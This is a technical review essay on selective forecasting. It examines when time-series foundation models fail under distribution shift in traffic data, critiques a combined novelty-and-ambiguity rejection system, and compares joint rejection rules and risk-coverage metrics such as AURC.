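The rush-hour case comes from Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*. In their example, traffic moving at 55 mph at 6:45 a.m. will either stay near that speed or drop to 15 mph once a bottleneck forms further along the road. They tested Chronos-T5, Chronos-Bolt and Moirai on congestion-prone roads in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. For Bay Area forecasts up to an hour ahead, the average error was about 3 mph overall but 11 mph in "transitions", periods when the road was neither clear throughout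 nor jammed throughout. The models' 90% intervals contained only 55% to 72% of outcomes in these periods.

Some of that shortfall comes from hindsight, because Wang and colleagues identify a transition by the speeds that followed the forecast. If a jam has a 4% chance, a correct 90% interval can leave it out, and will then miss every time a jam occurs. But a simple lookup of what had followed similar speeds at the same sensor did better than the models. Its intervals contained 82% of outcomes in Bay Area transitions, and its overall error was about the same as theirs. The models could therefore have represented the two possible futures better. A novelty detector would not help, because a busy road at 6:45 a.m. is an ordinary input.

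### Two worlds with the same inputs

A familiar window can still get a bad forecast, however good the novelty detector is. Suppose daily demand is either high or low, and the forecaster's window contains only today's value. In world A, tomorrow is the same as today 90% of the time. In world B, it is the opposite 90% of the time. A forecaster trained in world A predicts that tomorrow will be the same as today, which is right 90% of the time in A but 10% in B.

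In both worlds, half of all days are high and half are low, so the windows have exactly the same distribution. A novelty detector computes some score T(x) from the window. Whatever the formula for T, its values also have the same distribution in both worlds, and for every threshold t

P(T(x) > t in world A) = P(T(x) > t in world B)

If the detector rejects 5% of windows in A, it also rejects 5% in B, even though nine in ten forecasts in B are wrong. Better features or a larger network would change T, but the equation holds for any T.

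*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) makes this argument about automated risk decisions. In its experiments, a change in p(y | x) alone had exactly zero effect on every monitoring statistic that did not use outcomes. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) uses the usual terms: virtual drift changes only p(x), real drift changes only p(y | x), and mixture drift changes both. Without outcomes, a monitor can detect virtual and mixture drift but not real drift.

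*On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (2026) points out that the expected future given the same input can differ between users as well as over time. For example, two households may have used electricity in the same way all week, but if one leaves for a holiday tonight, their use will probably differ from then on.

In a time series, the system can tell worlds A and B apart by comparing consecutive windows, because a high day usually follows a high day in A but a low day in B. However, the second window contains the outcome of the first forecast, so this comparison is a check on realised errors, which is a separate safeguard. A longer window would also reveal the difference, but only some time after the change.

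A change in p(y | x), known as real drift, doesn't always make forecasts worse, either. If the chance that tomorrow matches today rises from 90% to 99%, a forecaster that always predicts a match makes a tenth as many mistakes. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) calls the connection between real drift and a model's loss "rather vague" because it depends heavily on the type of model and the setup.

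### Nine shifts in traffic data

The two-worlds argument shows what can go wrong in principle. In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) examined how distance and error relate in practice by running Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, without further training, on three traffic datasets: speeds from 207 sensors in Los Angeles, speeds from 325 sensors in the Bay Area, and vehicle counts from 716 sensors in San Diego. Each window contained 512 readings, and the horizon was 12 steps, which is one hour for the speeds and three hours for the counts.

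In each dataset they compared weekdays with weekends, rush hours with the rest of the day, and most of the sensors with a held-out group from one area. This gives nine settings. They measured the size of each shift in three ways, all based on raw readings. The mean difference is the gap between the two averages. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic finds the value at which the shares of readings below it differ most between the two groups, and reports that difference. The Wasserstein-1 distance compares the groups quantile by quantile:

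W₁ = ∫ |Q₁(u) − Q₂(u)| du, for u from 0 to 1

Here Q₁(u) and Q₂(u) are the two groups' quantiles at level u. For groups of equal size, the distance is the average gap between readings after sorting each group and pairing them in order. For example, the distance between the groups 10, 20, 30 and 20, 40, 60 is (10 + 20 + 30) / 3 = 20.

The table shows this distance and the change in each model's mean absolute error. Distances are in miles per hour for the first two datasets and in vehicles per 15 minutes for San Diego, so they are comparable only within a dataset.

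| Dataset | Shift | Distance | Chronos-2 error | TimesFM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Weekends | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| Los Angeles | Off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| Los Angeles | Held-out sensors | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| Bay Area | Weekends | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| Bay Area | Off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| Bay Area | Held-out sensors | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
| San Diego | Weekends | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
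| San Diego | Off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |
| San Diego | Held-out sensors | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |

Error held steady or fell in seven of the nine settings. Off-peak hours had the largest distance in every dataset, yet both models forecast them with much lower error than rush hours. San Diego weekends had the smallest distance in their dataset, but error rose by 29% for Chronos-2 and 8% for TimesFM.

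To compare all nine settings, Bishi and colleagues divided each distance by the largest in its dataset and averaged the two models' error changes. The rank correlation between distance and error change was −0.47 (p = 0.20). If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur about one time in five, so the result shows no reliable relation in either direction. The other two measures gave correlations of −0.25 and −0.41, which could also be due to chance. With only nine settings, the test could easily miss a weak positive relation.

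The correlation may be negative only because quiet roads are easy to forecast. When Bishi and colleagues measured each model's performance relative to a simple historical-average baseline, the correlation was +0.02. San Diego weekends still showed the largest loss of skill. The held-out sensors in Los Angeles no longer counted as a failure, because the baseline did even worse there.

Whether a shift is harmless also depends on the error measure. In San Diego's off-peak hours, the largest shift in the dataset, Chronos-2's absolute error fell by 34% but its relative error rose by 63%. Traffic is light in those hours, so an error of a few vehicles is a large percentage of the total.

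Two of the results are fragile. When Bishi and colleagues resampled the calendar days, the 95% interval for San Diego's weekend increase in error was 13% to 45% for Chronos-2 but −2% to 20% for TimesFM, so the TimesFM increase may be due to chance. When they divided San Diego's sensors into a different number of areas, the result for the held-out sensors changed sign, which lowers the count of harmless shifts from seven to six.

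### Why a change of level can look severe and do no harm

Chronos-2 and TimesFM both use instance normalisation. Write m(x) and s(x) for the window's mean and standard deviation, and g for the network that forecasts from the rescaled window z. In its basic form, such a forecaster is

z = (x − m(x)) / s(x)

f(x) = s(x) · g(z) + m(x)

Now multiply every reading by a positive number a and add b. The mean becomes a · m(x) + b and the standard deviation becomes a · s(x). The rescaled window is

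(ax + b − a · m(x) − b) / (a · s(x)) = (x − m(x)) / s(x) = z

The network therefore receives exactly the same input as before, and

f(ax + b) = a · s(x) · g(z) + a · m(x) + b = a · f(x) + b

For example, the window (8, 12) has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, so z = (−1, 1). If g returns 1.5, the forecast is 2 × 1.5 + 10 = 13. Doubling the readings and adding 1,000 gives the window (1016, 1024), with a mean of 1,020 and a standard deviation of 4. Since z is still (−1, 1), the forecast is 4 × 1.5 + 1,020 = 1,026, which is 2 × 13 + 1,000.

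If a whole series rises by b, in both the input window and the forecast horizon, the forecast and the outcome both rise by b, so the error stays the same. The Wasserstein-1 distance between the old and new readings is |b|, which can be as large as we like. If a holiday halves all the traffic, the distance may be large, but the absolute error halves and the relative error doesn't change.

Bishi and colleagues checked this property on the released models. Doubling a real window exactly doubled Chronos-2's forecasts. Adding 1,000 to the window changed the average error by 0.78%, which they attribute to the model's low-precision arithmetic. TimesFM, which updates its mean and standard deviation as it moves through the window, deviated by less than two parts in ten million.

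The error stays the same only if the future changes in the same way as the window, which may not happen on a road near its capacity.

Wasserstein-1 also ignores the order of the readings, so it would miss a morning rush that simply moved from 8 a.m. to noon.

Removing level and scale before measuring the distance did not solve the problem. Bishi and colleagues standardised each window as the models do and recomputed two of the measures. Larger distances went with less degradation, with correlations of −0.56 for Wasserstein-1 and −0.44 for Kolmogorov–Smirnov. The proof explains how a large distance can be harmless, but it doesn't identify which shifts are harmful.

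### Evidence that distance can predict error

The audit cites a study that found the opposite when comparing whole datasets. Chen, Mehra and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Time-Series Dataset Similarity using Wasserstein Distance*, took 30 public datasets on subjects such as electricity, weather and web traffic, and scaled the values to between 0 and 1. From each dataset they drew 20,000 windows of 48 steps and fitted a multivariate normal distribution with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ. The squared distance between datasets 1 and 2 is then

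d² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The first term compares the average windows. The second term compares how readings vary and how they move together across the 48 steps. Here, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

Chen and colleagues then trained two forecasters, Lag-Llama and PatchTST, from scratch on one dataset at a time and tested them on all 30. When they trained on hourly road traffic or hourly electricity use, the correlation between distance and loss was above 0.60. They chose these two datasets as representative examples, but some others gave negative correlations, including one of hourly Uber trips.

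Later work by some of the same researchers found weaker relationships on average. *TSDS-Toolbox* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported a correlation of 0.60 for the foundation model Time-MoE but only 0.27 for Lag-Llama, across 25 datasets. *DISC* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 46 datasets and measured the correlation on 14 of them. The correlation for the same Wasserstein distance averaged 0.33 and ranged from 0.01 to 0.52, depending on the model and whether it had been adapted to the new data. A learned combination of several distances averaged 0.60, but this was measured on only one split of the datasets. Liu, Chen and colleagues warn that the loss also reflects how hard each target dataset is to forecast, so these correlations do not isolate the effect of differing from the training data.

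The measure of similarity also matters. *The impact of data set similarity and diversity on transfer learning success* (2024) found that similarity in a large set of computed features was related to the bias of forecasts on new data, but it found no relation between the results and a distance based on the shapes of the series.

Bishi and colleagues suggest that their result differs from that of Chen and colleagues because separate datasets differ greatly in level and scale. This is probably only part of the explanation, since Chen and colleagues had already rescaled the data. Chen and colleagues' distance measure also partly reflects time order, through the covariance between steps, while the audit's measures ignore order completely. In addition, Chen and colleagues measured distance from each forecaster's training data. The audit compares two parts of the user's own data, such as weekdays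 and weekends, and doesn't compare either with the data used to train Chronos-2 and TimesFM. Those pretraining datasets are not public, so both parts may resemble them, or neither may.

The audit's conclusions are narrow because it covers only one domain and two models, and measures distances only between large groups of readings. It also computes those distances using the readings to be forecast, which a system doesn't have when it makes the forecast. The audit doesn't test detectors that compare each incoming window with earlier windows in a feature space, and these might do better or worse.

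### The San Diego weekends

The weekend failure occurred mostly on Saturdays. Chronos-2's error was 67% higher on Saturdays than on weekdays, but only 2% higher on Sundays. TimesFM's was 34% higher on Saturdays and 10% lower on Sundays. The length of the window probably explains this. In San Diego, 512 readings cover 128 hours, or five days and eight hours. A window ending at noon on Saturday starts at 4 a.m. on Monday, so it contains no earlier weekend day. A window ending at noon on Sunday contains all of Saturday.

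Early on Saturday morning, the models' input window looks much like the end of any other working day, but the day that follows is different. This is close to the two-worlds example, and it would be hard to detect from the window alone. Shortening the window to 48 hours changed weekend error by only about 3%, while shortening it to 24 hours clearly increased it. A more informative test would use a window longer than a week, which would include the previous Saturday.

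Unfamiliar inputs did lead to bad forecasts from Graph WaveNet, a network designed for traffic, which Bishi and colleagues trained on the dataset itself. They used two training samples of the same size, one that included weekends and one that contained only weekdays. Leaving out weekends nearly doubled the network's weekend error, from 15.35 to 29.27 vehicles per 15 minutes. Weekends nevertheless had the smallest measured distance in the dataset, so the distance did not reflect how unfamiliar they were.

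Bishi and colleagues also tried to correct Chronos-2's forecasts by adding a small component that adjusts itself to each window. They prepared it on weekday data, where it reduced the model's quantile loss by 13%. On weekends, it raised the mean absolute error from 26.14 to 27.80.

A much simpler method worked better, which was to choose the forecaster by whether the forecast is for a weekday or a weekend. The timestamp shows this in advance. For weekdays and weekends separately, Bishi and colleagues picked whichever of Chronos-2, TimesFM and the historical average had the lowest error on validation data. The resulting router uses Chronos-2 on weekdays and the historical average on weekends.

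| Forecaster | Weekend error | Error over the whole test period |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 26.14 | 21.70 |
| TimesFM | 23.82 | 22.20 |
| Timestamp router | 21.57 | 20.46 |
| Graph WaveNet, trained on all days | 16.21 | 18.50 |

In effect, the router replaces Chronos-2's forecast with a fallback every weekend. The fallback can be more accurate because it uses past data outside Chronos-2's window. Graph WaveNet was still more accurate, so a user with enough local data would get better forecasts by training a model on it.

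The router works without a novelty score or an uncertainty estimate, but it needs past outcomes from every condition it handles. It can learn that Chronos-2 does badly on weekends only because the validation data include weekends, and it has no rule for a bridge closure that has never happened before.

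## What is gained by testing for both ambiguity and novelty?

An ambiguity score can be falsely low on an unfamiliar window, and a novelty score doesn't show which familiar windows are hard to forecast. Running both tests should cover both weaknesses. Feng and colleagues built a time-series system that does this, and their experiments are the most direct evidence of how much it helps.

Their system runs its autoencoder-based novelty test first, then compares the forecast's estimated error variance with a second threshold. A forecast has to pass both tests, so the order of the tests affects the amount of computation but not which forecasts the system issues.

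### Rejecting one forecast in ten

Feng and colleagues added the two tests to three neural forecasters, TimeXer, PAttn and Autoformer. They used five datasets: three sets of readings from electricity transformers (ETTm2, ETTh1 and ETTh2), weather measurements and exchange rates. Horizons were 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps, and the system rejected 10% of forecasts. The table shows how much lower the error was for issued forecasts than for all forecasts, averaged over the four horizons.

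| Dataset | TimeXer | PAttn | Autoformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm2 | 13.0% | 14.0% | 14.9% |
| Weather | 4.5% | 6.6% | 5.0% |
| ETTh1 | 3.9% | 4.4% | 3.2% |
| ETTh2 | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Exchange rates | 2.2% | 1.7% | 2.1% |

Error fell in all 60 combinations of forecaster, dataset and horizon, but the size of the gain depended mostly on the dataset. With TimeXer at a horizon of 96 steps, error fell from 0.1686 to 0.1438 on ETTm2 but only from 0.3942 to 0.3897 on ETTh1. The paper describes the gains as substantial on ETTh2 and more modest on ETTm2, although its reported gains are larger on ETTm2. It also describes the gains as larger at short horizons, but TimeXer's gain on ETTh1 was smallest at 96 steps and largest at 336.

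These averages also reveal how bad the rejected forecasts were. If R is their average error, then on ETTm2

0.1686 = 0.9 × 0.1438 + 0.1 × R

which gives R = 0.39, more than twice the overall average. On ETTh1 the same calculation gives R = 0.43, only 10% above the average of 0.39. The system withheld one forecast in ten there, and those forecasts were hardly worse than the rest.

### Absolute error or squared error?

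Feng and colleagues label the errors above as mean absolute error (MAE) and give mean squared error (MSE) in a separate column. For TimeXer, the two columns never differ by more than 5% across 20 combinations of dataset and horizon, which would be a strange coincidence. In *TimeXer* (2024), the paper that introduced the forecaster, the two measures are often far apart on the same benchmarks.

| Dataset and horizon | Reported as MAE | Reported as MSE | TimeXer's published MAE | TimeXer's published MSE |
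|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm2, 96 | 0.169 | 0.173 | 0.256 | 0.171 |
| ETTm2, 336 | 0.294 | 0.299 | 0.338 | 0.296 |
| ETTh2, 96 | 0.289 | 0.294 | 0.338 | 0.286 |
| Weather, 96 | 0.165 | 0.169 | 0.205 | 0.157 |
| ETTh1, 96 | 0.394 | 0.400 | 0.403 | 0.382 |

In the first four rows, both reported columns are close to the published MSE and well below the published MAE. On ETTh1, the published MSE and MAE are too similar to tell which one the columns match. The column labelled MAE therefore most likely contains squared errors too. Squared errors make the gains look larger than they would in the original units, because a 15% fall in mean squared error is an 8% fall in its square root.

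If the errors are squared, they can be compared directly with c, the penalty for abstaining. Rejecting this tenth of the forecasts is better than issuing them all if c is below R, the average error of the rejected forecasts, and better than rejecting them all if c is above the average error of the issued forecasts. Both conditions hold on ETTm2 when c is between 0.14 and 0.39. On ETTh1 they hold only when c is between 0.39 and 0.43, so very few users would benefit.

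### From 2% to 16% rejected

For TimeXer on ETTm2, Feng and colleagues also varied the rejection rate. The table shows the error of the forecasts that remained.

| Rejected | 96 steps | 192 steps | 336 steps | 720 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1686 | 0.2341 | 0.2939 | 0.3952 |
| 2% | 0.1590 | 0.2239 | 0.2871 | 0.3816 |
| 6% | 0.1507 | 0.2095 | 0.2723 | 0.3619 |
| 10% | 0.1438 | 0.2005 | 0.2623 | 0.3473 |
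| 12% | 0.1406 | 0.1929 | 0.2560 | 0.3380 |
| 16% | 0.1374 | 0.1890 | 0.2510 | 0.3338 |

They conclude that the benefit levels off as the rejection rate rises, perhaps because the remaining errors are inherent in the model. But any rejector that removes the worst forecasts first will show diminishing gains, and the numbers don't show a plateau yet. At 96 steps, the first 2% of forecasts that the system rejected had an average error of about 0.64. The extra forecasts it rejected when the rate rose from 12% to 16% still had an average error of about 0.21, roughly 50% higher than the 0.137 average for those it kept.

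These slices are approximate because they depend on the exact rejection rates, and the rates given are the same round numbers at every horizon. Either those numbers are targets, which the actual rates may have missed, or the thresholds were fitted to the test windows, which a deployed system couldn't do.

### Which test did the work?

Feng and colleagues switched off each test in turn to isolate its effect. These are the errors on ETTm2 for two of the horizons.

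| Forecaster and horizon | No rejection | Novelty only | Ambiguity only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeXer, 192 | 0.2341 | 0.2234 | 0.2080 | 0.2005 |
| TimeXer, 336 | 0.2939 | 0.2787 | 0.2754 | 0.2623 |
| PAttn, 192 | 0.2415 | 0.2306 | 0.2116 | 0.2040 |
| PAttn, 336 | 0.3033 | 0.2883 | 0.2788 | 0.2660 |

Using both tests gave the lowest error every time, and the ambiguity test alone always did better than the novelty test alone. But the paper doesn't give the rejection rates for each test alone. If, for example, the novelty test alone rejected 3% of forecasts and the two tests together rejected 10%, the lower error with both might come entirely from rejecting more forecasts.

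The earlier table makes this a serious possibility. At 192 steps, the combined system had an error of 0.2239 when it rejected 2% of forecasts, about the same error as the novelty test alone had. By interpolation, it would match the ambiguity test alone at a rejection rate of about 7%. At 336 steps, the matching rates are about 4% for novelty and 5% for ambiguity. In both cases the two rates add up to about 9%, close to the combined system's 10%. We would expect this if switching off one test left the other with its old threshold, so that it rejected fewer forecasts.

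In that case, the ablation shows that the two tests mostly reject different windows and that both find forecasts with above-average errors. It doesn't show that using both tests works better than rejecting 10% of windows with the ambiguity test alone. A fair comparison would give every version the same rejection rate.

### A threshold computed from the variance it is meant to judge

The ambiguity test has a more basic problem. Feng and colleagues define the error variance s² as the sum of the squared training errors divided by N − 1, where N is the number of errors. This is one number for the whole training set, so it can't distinguish one window from another. They then construct a confidence interval of width

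W = 2t · s/√N

where t is a factor from Student's t distribution, and reject a forecast if

s² > (W / 2t)²

Since W / 2t is s/√N, the right-hand side is s²/N, and the rule would reject every forecast, whatever the window. With s² = 4 and N = 100, for example, it compares 4 with 0.04. At one point the paper's algebra omits the N, which makes the right-hand side s², and the rule would then reject nothing.

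The test makes sense if the user chooses W as the widest acceptable interval and the system estimates a separate variance v(x) for each window. It then becomes the familiar rule of rejecting when v(x) exceeds a constant, and the t distribution only changes how the user expresses that constant.

The ambiguity test depends on v(x), the variance for a new window. Feng and colleagues assume that it can be estimated from the model's uncertainty or other internal measures, but they don't specify one. The network in *TimeXer* is trained on squared error and outputs a single forecast with no variance, so they must have added something to it. The thresholds they report for this test lie between 0.55 and 0.99, and they mention a default of 0.5. This suggests a trained rejector whose score runs from 0 to 1, like the extra output of SelectiveNet. Without a description of that component, other researchers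 can't reproduce the test.

### Is the system never worse than random rejection?

Feng and colleagues also argue that their system can't do worse than rejecting the same share of forecasts at random. Random rejection leaves the average error of the issued forecasts unchanged, while ideal rejection lowers it as far as possible. Their proof then assumes that the system is at least as selective as random rejection, which is what it is supposed to prove.

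A rejector certainly can do worse than chance, as interval width did on the monthly tourism data of Inácio and colleagues.

The measured results are better than the proof. Random rejection would have left the error unchanged on average, whereas the system lowered it in all 60 comparisons. A random baseline would show how much the error varies by chance. This hardly matters for a 15% gain on ETTm2, but it matters more for TimeXer's error on exchange rates at 192 steps, which fell by only 0.8%. Because consecutive windows overlap, a real rejector tends to withhold long runs of forecasts. The baseline should therefore withhold random runs of similar length, because their average error varies much more than that of scattered windows.

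The paper includes no test set with a deliberate shift, and its benchmarks don't mark which windows are novel. The windows rejected by the novelty test had above-average errors, but they may have been volatile windows of a familiar kind, which are often both far from the average window and hard to forecast. In that case, the novelty test could be acting as a second ambiguity test. To find out, researchers could leave a season or a site out of the training data and check how many of the bad forecasts for that season or site each test catches.

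### A joint rule from classification

Feng and colleagues' system has two thresholds, but their method doesn't determine how strict one should be relative to the other. Research on classifiers offers a more principled answer. In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) consider an image classifier that receives both familiar images and images of objects for which it has no label. A correct answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer on a familiar image has a loss of β, and any answer on an unfamiliar image has a loss of 1 − β. The aim is to minimise the average loss over the images the classifier accepts.

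With this loss, confusing an unfamiliar image with a misclassified familiar one does no harm, since the system should reject both. A score can therefore be better at detecting novelty but worse for deciding what to reject. Xia and Bouganis compared the classifier's top-class probability with the energy score, a popular novelty score computed from the classifier's raw outputs. The energy score separated familiar from unfamiliar images better, but it did so by scoring misclassified familiar images more like correctly classified ones, and it was worse for deciding which answers to reject.

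They propose a combined score called SIRC. Write p for the top-class probability and z for the number of standard deviations by which a feature-based score falls below its average on familiar images. With their default settings, the system rejects an image if the following number is too high:

(1 − p) · (1 + exp(z − 3))

For a typical familiar image, z is 0 and the second factor is 1.05, so the decision depends almost entirely on p. The factor rises to 2 at z = 3 and 8.4 at z = 5. But if the classifier gives its answer a probability of 1, the product is 0 no matter how unfamiliar the image is, so the novelty warning is lost when it matters most.

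Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best possible rule instead. They minimise

w · P_in(accepted and wrong) + c_in · P_in(rejected) + c_out · P_out(accepted)

Here P_in and P_out are probabilities over familiar and unfamiliar inputs, c_in is the cost of rejecting a familiar input, c_out is the cost of accepting an unfamiliar one, and w = 1 − c_in − c_out. As with squared error, the best policy takes the cheaper option at each input separately. If p_in(x) and p_out(x) are the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs at x, accepting x contributes w(1 − p) · p_in(x) + c_out · p_out(x) to the cost, and rejecting it contributes c_in · p_in(x). Dividing both by p_in(x) gives the rule:

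reject if w · (1 − p) + c_out · p_out(x)/p_in(x) > c_in

The first term is the expected error. The second is a density ratio, which is large when x is much more typical of unfamiliar inputs than of familiar ones. The rule reduces to Chow's if c_out is 0 and depends only on the density ratio if w is 0. Because the terms are added rather than multiplied, a confident classifier can't cancel a strong novelty signal. If p_in(x) is 0, the rule always rejects x.

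Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, show that the sum remains optimal for any loss on familiar inputs if the set of possible answers is finite. It also remains optimal if the designer sets limits instead of penalties, such as a minimum share of familiar inputs to accept and a maximum share of unfamiliar ones.

### Carrying the rule over to squared error

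No published work appears to extend this joint rule to forecasting, or to regression more generally. *Distributional regression with reject option* (Dombry and Zaoui, 2025) comes close to the ambiguity part of the rule. Its model predicts a whole distribution and abstains where uncertainty is high, with the rejection rate set using unlabelled data.

The derivation carries over if the forecast's expected error replaces the fixed penalty for accepting an unfamiliar input window, because a forecast for such a window can be accurate.

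Suppose a share π of windows comes from a new source. Write r_in(x) for the forecast's expected squared error if window x comes from the familiar source, and r_out(x) if it comes from the new one. Comparing the cost of issuing with the cost of rejecting, as before, gives

reject if r_in(x) + (r_out(x) − c) · π/(1 − π) · p_out(x)/p_in(x) > c

This is the original squared-error rule applied to the mixture of both sources. If forecasts on the new source are worse than abstaining, r_out(x) is above c and novelty counts against issuing the forecast. If they are better, as with the holiday traffic, the second term is negative and novelty counts in favour of issuing it. Franc and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that predicting on an unfamiliar input is always worse than rejecting it.

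For example, let c = 9, π = 5% and r_out = 25 for every window. The density ratio is then multiplied by 16 × 0.05/0.95 = 0.84. The next table compares the joint rule with a system with separate thresholds of 9 for the expected error and 6 for the density ratio.

| Expected error if familiar | Density ratio | Joint score | Joint rule | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4.8 | Issue | Issue |
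| 8 | 1 | 8.8 | Issue | Issue |
| 4 | 5 | 8.2 | Issue | Issue |
| 8 | 5 | 12.2 | Reject | Issue |

The window in the last row narrowly passes both separate tests. But it has a 21% chance of coming from the new source, so its expected squared error is 0.79 × 8 + 0.21 × 25 ≈ 11.5, which exceeds the penalty for abstaining.

However, using separate thresholds may lose little in practice. Suppose the latent features of familiar windows follow a normal distribution and those of novel windows are spread evenly over a wide region. The density ratio is then proportional to exp(D²/2), where D is the Mahalanobis distance, so it rises very quickly with distance. In the example, the joint rule rejects a window with an expected error of 8 once the ratio exceeds 1.2, and a window with an expected error of 4 once it exceeds 5.9. If the first limit corresponds to a distance of 5, the second corresponds to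 5.3. A single distance threshold for all windows, as Feng and colleagues use, would be nearly as good. The joint rule helps more when familiar and novel windows overlap, so that many windows could plausibly be either.

### Four quantities to estimate

Applying the joint rule requires r_in(x), r_out(x), π and the density ratio. Every squared-error rule needs r_in(x), the ambiguity estimate. *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios* (2024) points out that there are many methods for producing calibrated probabilities from classifiers, but that it is quite difficult to learn a regression model that outputs reliable probabilities.

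The density ratio is harder because it requires a distribution for inputs that nobody has collected. Narasimhan and colleagues tried using an ordinary novelty score instead. The next table shows some results for classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories) and on the larger ImageNet. Half of the test images were unfamiliar, and accepting one of them counted three times as much as misclassifying a familiar image. The numbers summarise the loss over all rejection rates, so lower is better. "Feature size" adds up the absolute values of the network's internal features, and "residual" measures the part of the features that lies outside the main directions of the training data.

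| Rejection score | CIFAR-100, house numbers | CIFAR-100, textures | ImageNet, faces | ImageNet, textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 0.318 | 0.350 | 0.241 | 0.220 |
| SIRC, feature size | 0.295 | 0.325 | 0.248 | 0.226 |
| Sum, feature size | 0.223 | 0.241 | 0.337 | 0.270 |
| SIRC, residual | 0.270 | 0.355 | 0.178 | 0.219 |
| Sum, residual | 0.204 | 0.461 | 0.145 | 0.252 |

Different versions of the sum had the lowest loss in three of the four columns and the highest loss in every column except the first. On ImageNet, the version that used feature size did worse than top-class probability on all eight unfamiliar datasets. The rule is optimal only with the true density ratio, and adding a novelty term based on a poor substitute can be worse than not testing for novelty. SIRC never did much worse than top-class probability in these four columns, presumably because its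 novelty factor stays close to 1 for most familiar images.

Another approach is to learn the ratio from a sample of unlabelled inputs collected during use, some familiar and some not. Narasimhan and colleagues train a network to distinguish this sample from the training data, and its output gives the ratio p_mix(x)/p_in(x), where p_mix is the density of the collected inputs. If a share m of the sample is familiar, then

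p_out(x)/p_in(x) = (p_mix(x)/p_in(x) − m) / (1 − m)

With m = 0.9 and a measured ratio of 1.4, the density ratio is (1.4 − 0.9)/0.1 = 5. The estimate of m is the average measured ratio over inputs that are certainly familiar. On CIFAR-100, this approach often gave the best results when the unfamiliar images in the sample were of the same kind as those in the test, and was less reliable when they were different.

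This approach is attractive because a forecaster in use collects unlabelled windows automatically. These windows also provide an estimate of π, since the familiar share m is 1 − π if the sample is representative. But the network can't learn to recognise novel windows until the sample contains some, so it will miss the first ones. The small denominator also magnifies errors. If the measured ratio were 1.5 instead of 1.4, the density ratio would be 6 instead of 5. And a network that reads raw values could tell recent windows from old ones just by a slow rise in level, which may not harm the forecasts.

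The remaining term is r_out(x), the expected error on windows from the new source. The designer can't estimate it from unlabelled windows, because it depends on what happens after them. But the designer can simulate novelty by training the forecaster without one site or season and measuring its errors on the omitted data, much as Bishi and colleagues did with weekends. The reliability of this estimate depends on how closely the omitted data resemble the new data.

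## How should the trade-off between abstention and error be measured?

The same rejection score can look good or bad depending on how many forecasts the user is willing to give up and how the rejected forecasts are counted in the average.

### A risk–coverage curve from ten forecasts

Suppose a forecaster makes ten forecasts with squared errors of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 20, an average of 5. Two rejection scores, A and B, rank them differently. These are the errors in the order in which each score would reject them:

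A: 8, 20, 3, 6, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 3

B: 20, 8, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 6

Score A ranks the two worst forecasts as the riskiest but ranks the rest unreliably. Score B ranks every forecast correctly except the one with an error of 6, which it ranks as the safest. Removing forecasts one at a time from the front of each list gives the selective risk at every coverage.

| Coverage | A | B | Oracle | Random |
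|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 90% | 4.67 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 5.00 |
| 80% | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 5.00 |
| 70% | 2.71 | 2.57 | 2.29 | 5.00 |
| 60% | 2.17 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 50% | 2.20 | 2.40 | 1.80 | 5.00 |
| 40% | 1.75 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 5.00 |
| 30% | 2.00 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 5.00 |
| 20% | 2.50 | 3.50 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 10% | 3.00 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

Each column is a risk–coverage curve. The oracle rejects the largest realised errors first. The random column averages many random rejection orders. Any single order would vary around 5, especially near the bottom, where few forecasts remain.

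The oracle column shows the most that a rejection score could reduce the error. If all ten errors were 5, the oracle's curve would be as flat as the random one, and no rejection score could reduce the error.

### AURC, AUCO, ErrDrop and AUGRC

Researchers often reduce such a curve to one number. The most common is AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve. With N forecasts it is the average of a column:

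AURC = (1/N) · sum of the selective risks with 1, 2, …, N forecasts issued

According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the area under the risk-coverage curve estimates the expected selective risk of a system whose target coverage is chosen uniformly at random.

AUCO is the area between a score's curve and the oracle's curve, which here equals the score's AURC minus the oracle's AURC. ErrDrop is the error without rejection divided by the error at the lowest coverage tested. Inácio and colleagues use both for forecasting and credit them to earlier work on predicting molecular properties.

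Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose a different area, AUGRC. It uses the generalised risk, which divides the total error of the issued forecasts by the number of all forecasts, including the rejected ones:

generalised risk = (sum of errors on issued forecasts) / N = coverage × selective risk

At 80% coverage, the eight forecasts that A issues have a total error of 22. The selective risk is 22/8 = 2.75 and the generalised risk is 22/10 = 2.2. AUGRC averages the generalised risk over all coverage levels.

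| Measure | A | B | Oracle | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURC (lower is better) | 2.87 | 3.32 | 2.20 | 5.00 |
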